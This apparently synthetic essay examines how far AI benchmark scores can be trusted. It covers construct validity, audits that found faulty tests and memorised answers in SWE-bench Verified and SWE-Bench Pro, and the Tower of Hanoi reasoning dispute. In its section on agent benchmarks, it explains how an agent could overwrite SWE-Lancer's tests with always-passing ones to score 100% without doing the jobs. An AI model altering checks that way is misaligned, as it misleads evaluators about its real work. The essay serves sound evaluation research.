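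The example is reasoning, and the network comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities. In that theory, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, judging syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. A reasoning score is a weighted average over these tasks and should rise with working memory. Freiesleben adds that it should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If models with high reasoning scores have very poor working memory, either the benchmarks or the theory must be wrong. Freiesleben recognizes this as Duhem's problem and would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have less experience with validation than psychologists do.

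A theory of human abilities is useful here because listeners will take "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. But abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. Researchers also have to specify how strong each relation in the network should be. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory predicts that all abilities correlate to some extent, so the overlap that Desai and colleagues found between reasoning and knowledge does not contradict the theory until someone specifies how much overlap is too much. Psychologists have rarely done this work. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, writes that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

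The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that correlations are not enough and that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben replies that this would rule out nearly every capability claim, because nobody has yet found anything inside a language model that clearly corresponds to reasoning as a whole. Kalaitzidis sets a similarly demanding standard, rejecting any benchmark that a system could pass without the mechanism in question. That standard suits claims about how a model works but seems too strict for claims about what a model can do.

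Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask for an argument supporting each interpretation or use of a test's scores, rather than a single judgment of the test itself. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adapts this approach into four steps: state the conclusion, list the conditions it requires, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

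Its main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many people took this as progress in recognizing images generally. When researchers later rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The scoring was also odd, because a model got five guesses per photograph. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would earn full marks, but a model that named two other kinds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier would earn nothing.

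The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that models which rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image tests, but it does not support treating 3.57% as the error rate for image recognition in general.

Freiesleben objects that the argument-based approach gives little help in saying what an ability such as reasoning is. The dispute is narrower than it sounds, because *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which Freiesleben co-wrote, allows an argument to include a network, and Kane accepted that claims about theoretical traits usually need one.

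How much support a claim needs depends on its use. A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence that higher scores go with better tax forms, but it doesn't need a theory of reasoning. Someone who says that a model "can reason" leads people to expect that it will succeed on syllogisms, plans and legal cases that nobody has tested. To justify that expectation, the speaker needs a theory of which tasks belong together and evidence that they do in that model.

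## SWE-bench: do the tests recognize a correct solution?

SWE-bench, for about two years the standard measure of AI programming, grades every answer by running the code and checking what it does. This method seems unusually reliable, but the scores depend on the premise that the tests accept all correct solutions and only those. Software engineers have since checked the tests task by task and found that some reject correct solutions and others accept incorrect ones.

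### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. They then dropped any pull request that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

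The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of line changes, without seeing the tests. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it should show whether the bug is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it should show whether the patch has broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

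This procedure guarantees that the tests reject the unrepaired code and accept the human fix, but not that they give the right result for any other patch. They may reject a correct patch because it differs from the human fix, or accept a wrong one because they don't cover the cases where it fails.

### Screening the tasks by hand

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and found tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In one issue, a user reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The issue doesn't specify what the function should do instead, but a solution passes the hidden test only if it warns that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't read.

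To remove such tasks, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three people labelling each one. The reviewers rated from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had inadequate descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. In total, 68.3% were removed for these or other problems. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

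GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the old one. Removing hard but fair tasks could explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks that reviewers judged equally difficult, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

The screening mainly looked for tests that might reject a correct patch. Reviewers rated every task for this problem, but had only a free-text box for reporting tests that a wrong patch might pass.

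For a while the screening seemed to have worked. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) were confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. If the other 45 were invalid at the same rate, about 6% of the whole benchmark was invalid. The estimate rose to 10% if the same rate also held for tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved.

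### What the 2026 audit found

The best reported score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

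Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had narrow tests, which require some detail of the code that a correct patch need not share. In one task, users of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, want its diagrams to show a program's data types. The human fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the test file loads that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function with that name makes the test file crash before it checks any diagrams.

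Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, the human fix behind one task from sympy, a mathematics library, repaired three faults in the same function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fix the fault described and still fail. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

### Why 59.4% is not the error rate of the benchmark

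The three-fifths fault rate applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to all 500. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3, a strong model, kept failing them. Tests that reject correct patches are one cause of repeated failure, so faulty tasks are probably more common in the audited group than in the full set. o3 regularly passed the other 362 tasks, so few of those can have tests that ordinary correct patches fail, unless o3 already knew the details the tests required. Some of the 362 may have tests that wrong patches pass, but an audit of failures can't find those.

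The audit found 59.4% of 138 tasks faulty. That is 82 tasks, or at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, well above Brand and Denain's upper figure. They also started from tasks that models failed, but judged only 35% of the ones they examined to be invalid. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A solver that repaired every reported bug correctly, but had no knowledge of the hidden tests, would pass 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%, if it failed the 82 faulty ones. That is less than three points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Someone who took 100% as the maximum would have thought that the best model had 19 points left to gain.

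This ceiling is not strict, since a solver can guess a function's name or happen to repair all three faults. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100%, and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was even possible. If OpenAI's count is right, the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty tasks, even if it solved all the others. It may have inferred each project's conventions from the surrounding code or seen the fixes in training.

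### Fixes reproduced from memory

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of these tasks, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and correctly guessed that Django had added it around version 4.1.

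To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw out details it had not supplied itself. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for one Django task when given a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the altered code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of both the description and the fix. These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI does not report how many fixes each model could reproduce.

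Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect on scores by disguising the projects. They renamed files, functions and classes throughout, so that a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions, rewrote the code around the bug and reworded the issue. After changing the code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked. On the full benchmark, three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 percentage points. A fourth lost 14.4, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming lowered scores the most, and rewording the issue had almost no effect.

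The disguise may simply have made the tasks harder, since odd names are confusing. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This is the right control, but it is small, because 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On Verified, the disguise had reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

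Even the losses on Verified don't all come from remembered answers. A developer who has worked on Django for years would also be slower if someone changed all the names, and knowing Django is a real advantage to anyone who works on it. The score is misleading when a company uses it to predict how a model will do on private code the model has never seen.

A model exposed to `get_annotation` in training can pass a task that an equally able model fails, so contamination doesn't simply offset the strict tests. OpenAI found evidence that models exposed to a problem in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

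### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, also taken from the histories of software projects. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that the recommendation lasted five months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why the company withdrew it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

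Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate covers the whole public set, because the filter checked every task. It could be too low, since the engineers saw only the tasks the filter had flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online post that mentions a separate audit of the full benchmark, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

Many of the faults were like those already found in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. But OpenAI's count also includes tests that check too little and let incomplete patches through. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in their review for 4.1%.

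If all the broken tasks rejected correct patches, a perfect but uninformed solver would score about 70%. Some of those tasks have lenient tests instead, and leaving them out of the count raises the estimate to between 75% and 77%. The best reported score, which had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, was above even the higher estimate, so some of the top model's passes must have come from good guesses, incomplete patches or memory. Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted alongside the model's Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

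Ganhotra mainly objects that OpenAI published the conclusions of both audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone, or check whether they agree with the engineers. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail that lists what reviewers removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce and what precautions the designers took against leakage, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. This seems a modest request, given that companies use these scores to choose software.

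### Patches that pass and should not

Wrongly accepted patches are harder to find than wrongly rejected ones, because people investigate failures more readily than successes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an attempt to find them. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, 265 of which had passed the tests. They decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

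The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Evidently maintainers disagree with one another or change their minds. METR adjusted for this by treating a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, and the models' success rate based on maintainer reviews was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score.

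How far this counts against the tests depends on what "correct" means. The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the bug or because they broke other code, and the tests were clearly wrong to pass these. They rejected others because the code was clumsy or ignored the project's conventions. A clumsy patch that works is correct if the claim is that the model can fix bugs, but not if the claim is that a project could use its patches as they stand. If "correct" means only that the patch works, the figure is much smaller. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an earlier finding that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in Verified with incorrect patches.

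METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be different for current models.

METR also looked for the error that OpenAI had found. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI had counted 82 faulty tasks, but its engineers were judging whether the tests would reject some correct patches, while METR's maintainers were judging whether the tests had rejected a correct patch among these 31. The two results are compatible because a patch that fails a faulty test may also be wrong.

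### Points for doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In one benchmark, τ-bench, an agent deals with customers of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grader checks that the company's database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, three percentage points less than the agent that did nothing.

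The grader scores the outcome correctly here, because the ticket should stay as it was. But that outcome doesn't show that the agent understood the airline's rules. Zhu and colleagues therefore separate two conditions. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that only an agent with the ability being tested can complete the task.

Other benchmarks did not meet the first condition. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. By replacing each test with one that always passes, it could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, instead understated performance. Websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and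 lowered a leading open agent's score there by 28 points.

### What a score of 80% can mean

Both kinds of grading error fit into one formula. Let *t* be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, *s* the share of its correct answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Then:

observed rate = *t* · *s* + (1 − *t*) · *f*

Suppose the observed rate is 80%. If the grader rejects a fifth of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one (*s* = 0.8, *f* = 0), the model solves every task. If the grader accepts all correct answers but also 40% of wrong ones (*s* = 1, *f* = 0.4), the model solves 67% of them, since 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.4 is about 0.8. Running the model more often would make the 80% more precise but wouldn't show which case is true, just as measuring a star's disk again with the same telescope would not have shown Galileo that the disk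 was false.

As long as *s* is greater than *f*, anyone who knows both can work backwards:

*t* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the tests reject every correct patch on the 82 faulty tasks and accept no wrong ones, and the model's correct patches are spread evenly over the benchmark, then *s* is 0.836 and the 80.9% score on Verified gives a *t* of 97%. If instead the tests never reject a correct patch, but maintainers would refuse half of the patches that pass, *t* is about 40%. Neither figure is an estimate of what the model could do, because the 97% leaves out wrong patches that pass, and the 40% uses a rate from older models and a stricter idea of correctness. But each is based on a published finding about the same tests, and the two sets of assumptions lead to very different claims from the same score.

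A team that only wants to know which of two models is better may not need to correct the scores. If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the errors shrink the gap but the better model still scores higher. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, a real difference of 10 points shows up as 6.

Contamination undermines this defence because it makes *s* depend on the model. Two models might each solve 80% of the tasks, with tests that accept no wrong answers. If one model saw many of the hidden requirements in training and the other did not, the tests might accept 95% of the first model's correct patches but only 84% of the second's. The models would then score 76% and 67%, a nine-point gap despite equal ability.

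### Testing the tests

Estimating *s* requires correct answers that differ from the reference solution, and estimating *f* requires wrong answers that look plausible. SWE-bench's construction used neither kind, checking the tests only against the human fix and the untouched code. Neither check detected the faults in Verified and Pro.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) goes further in checking its graders. Working engineers wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, which come from 87 open-source projects. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change with no effect. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches that the grader must classify correctly. Some are alternative solutions, used to test whether the grader rejects correct work, and others are lazy or adversarial patches, used to test whether it accepts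 bad work. Pigott released 24 of the tasks and held back the other 76 to limit contamination. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

However, more than half of the tasks have no control patches, and Pigott chose the final 100 because they were difficult for current models. Like OpenAI's choice of 138 tasks that o3 kept failing, this selection favors tasks with faulty graders, because a grader that rejects correct patches makes a task look difficult. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs. If such a task has no alternative solution to try on the grader, the scores alone can't show whether the models' patches were wrong or the grader rejected correct ones.

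## Tower of Hanoi: does a failed answer show a missing ability?

SWE-bench's tests sometimes rejected correct patches. Grading was much simpler in a study that researchers at Apple published in June 2025, because a program could check each move in an answer against the rules of a puzzle. The dispute that followed was mostly about what a wrong answer shows.

*The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) examines reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers distrusted mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. People did better on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 problems were in their training data. Puzzles also let the researchers raise the difficulty in small steps without changing the rules.

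In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. To move the largest of *N* disks, the player must first move the other *N* − 1 out of the way, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

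The other three puzzles also grow with the number of pieces. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends along a line. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They generally analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time. An answer was a list of moves. It didn't have to be the shortest possible, but one illegal move made it wrong.

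Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to zero for both on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but began to fail at about eight. It failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left.

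Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". That conclusion depends on the premise that a model has reached a limit of its reasoning if it can't write out a complete, correct list of moves. Critics proposed several other explanations for the failure.

### Was there room for the answer?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is dated 10 June. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. *Bluesky Thread* (timkellogg.me, 2025) quotes Lawsen as saying the paper was meant as "obvious satire". The paper still spread widely, and some of its objections were sound.

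One objection was that the models had run out of space for their output. Lawsen cited a model that left a Tower of Hanoi solution unfinished and wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. The first version of Lawsen's comment assumed that a model had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. At ten tokens a move, that would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed.

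Readers pointed out that the models wrote the full list of moves only once. In the corrected version, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds it. Eight disks need only 2,550, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size. Even after the correction, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the mistaken claim that the tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of moves.

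Lawsen then suggested that the models were stopping well before they had to. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. A list that breaks the rules at move 40 is wrong whether or not the model would have finished it. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the objection had some merit.

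### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The researchers had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. They removed the puzzles from the revised paper, but replied that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases and ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

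The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their agent. Four or five pairs with a boat for three require planning, although the solution is much shorter. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with a boat for two, which can carry at most three pairs across, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier failure at that size does not show a limit of reasoning models in general.

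### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and others wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without giving a figure, and says there were too few trials for strong statistics.

Someone who can write that program knows, in some sense, how to solve the puzzle. However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model may have reproduced a program from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they explain why they didn't let the models use tools. They compare the models to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them. The teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands.

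"The Illusion of Thinking" reports an experiment in which the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The paper treats this as further evidence that the models are limited in following logical steps. But if the models could already produce the method and lost track of the steps while carrying it out, including it in the prompt wouldn't have helped.

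To rule out familiarity as the explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less well-known puzzle, and again saw no improvement. This check is weaker than it looks because the method they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, which can take many more steps than writing down the solution.

### How rare slips become a collapse

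A list of moves is flawless only if every move in it is right. If each move is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of a flawless list for *N* disks is

*P* = *p*^(2ᴺ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 44% |

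A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve most puzzles with eight disks and almost none with 13, even though its accuracy per move is the same in both. The score falls because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and a single wrong move makes the whole answer count as a failure.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps *H* that a model completes without error at a success rate *s*:

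*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With 99.9% accuracy per step, a model has about an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error, and with 99.99% it has the same chance of completing 6,931. This improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point would hardly show on a test of single moves, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

Some of Apple's figures fit this arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. A constant accuracy of 99.33% per move would give 18% at eight disks and 3% at nine, or on average less than one success in 25 attempts. The early first errors also fit, because at 99% accuracy per move the first mistake comes on average at move 100, however long the full solution is.

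The same explanation fits River Crossing poorly. To succeed less than 5% of the time on an 11-move puzzle, a model would have to get about a quarter of its moves wrong, which is too many to be rare slips in carrying out a known method. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

### Are the errors independent?

The formula assumes that *p* is the same at every move and in every attempt. If errors cluster in particular attempts, long flawless lists are far more likely. Suppose half of a model's attempts contain no slips and the other half have 99.8% accuracy per move. The average accuracy is still 99.9%, but the chance of a flawless list is 56% at ten disks and 50% at 13, where independent errors would give 0.03%.

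Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit a constant error rate either. It solved nearly all the puzzles with five disks, but it would have solved only 73% of them at 99% accuracy per move, the rate implied by a first error at about move 100 with ten disks. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. A constant rate would put the first error in about the same place for both.

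Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the assumption more directly and found that the independent-errors formula fits their data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, and cause a wrong token once they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is

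*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

If accuracy is 50% at 100 moves, this curve gives 94% at 50 moves and 16% at 200, while independent errors would give 71% and 25%. Accuracy therefore falls more steeply when inaccuracies accumulate, but is higher on short tasks.

They tested this on a ten-disk puzzle, varying only how many of its opening moves they asked for. They labelled the disks at random to make a memorized solution useless, and gave the model a rule that determined which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew longer. The formula has two adjustable numbers, so its good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. But the design separates the length of the list from the size of the puzzle, which Apple's experiment had varied together. The model also had no strategy to find, so a longer list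 was enough to cause a collapse.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, which answered without writing out any working, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by step 15. Accuracy at each step also declined as the task went on.

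To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more the model made at step 100. Larger models still had this problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

This effect can't lower the chance of a flawless list of answers, because until the first error there are no past errors to copy. An all-or-nothing score depends on how accurate the model stays when all its earlier answers are correct. Smaller models also got worse in that condition, while the largest were still nearly perfect after 100 steps.

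The argument has continued with newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four others on nine puzzles and again reports abrupt drops in accuracy. Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow, so they take a sudden collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching. Yet the same paper gives the chance of completing a solution of *L* steps as *p*ᴸ, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right, and notes that this formula leads to a sharp collapse. A model that applied the right method with a small error rate would therefore collapse too.

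### One move at a time

If long lists are the problem, asking for a few moves at a time might solve it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the last one reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They concluded that output length was not the only obstacle and that the model also had a cognitive limit. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but making no progress.

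That experiment addresses the output limit but keeps the same scoring. All 255 moves still have to be right, and nothing corrects a mistake. The models' aimless moves are harder to explain as slips, because they were legal but apparently no longer followed the plan.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) added error correction and solved the puzzle with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. In each request, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted. It made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

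If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one likely wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the full solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be almost zero. This calculation assumes that errors in repeated attempts are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. In the full solution, however, some errors clustered, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

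Accuracy on single moves also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, which is strong evidence that each step is no harder in a large puzzle. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could have solved the puzzle alone, since the researchers supplied the strategy and their software tracked the position and chose between the answers. *LEAD* (2026) also finds that models need a long task broken into parts to carry it out reliably.

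### The earlier dispute over emergent abilities

The effect of all-or-nothing scoring had already been central to another argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

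Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. If a ten-token answer counts only when all ten tokens are right, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90% as accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%. The ability improves steadily, but on a graph it seems to appear suddenly. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the jumps became smooth improvements. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives no partial credit.

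Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could hide gradual progress. Researchers now generally accept that a scoring rule can create a jump, and they check for this with finer measures. But Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, models stay at chance until their general skill at predicting text passes a threshold. This happens even when the scoring is continuous, so the scoring alone does not explain the jump on those tasks.

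### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a task, from competence, what they could do under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers who study language models readily acknowledge that a good score may not reflect competence, but seldom that a bad score may not reflect a lack of it. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence, when something else may have caused it.

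They describe three kinds of outside cause of failure. A test may demand an extra skill, as when researchers ask a model which of two sentences is more grammatical. Models often do better when researchers instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, which doesn't require it to make a judgment about grammar. A model may also have too little computation, for example because it has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. A small network trained on a form of addition had already developed a general method, but its test scores stayed low until further training removed the answers it had memorized.

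Unequal preparation can distort a comparison between people and language models. In one study, people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

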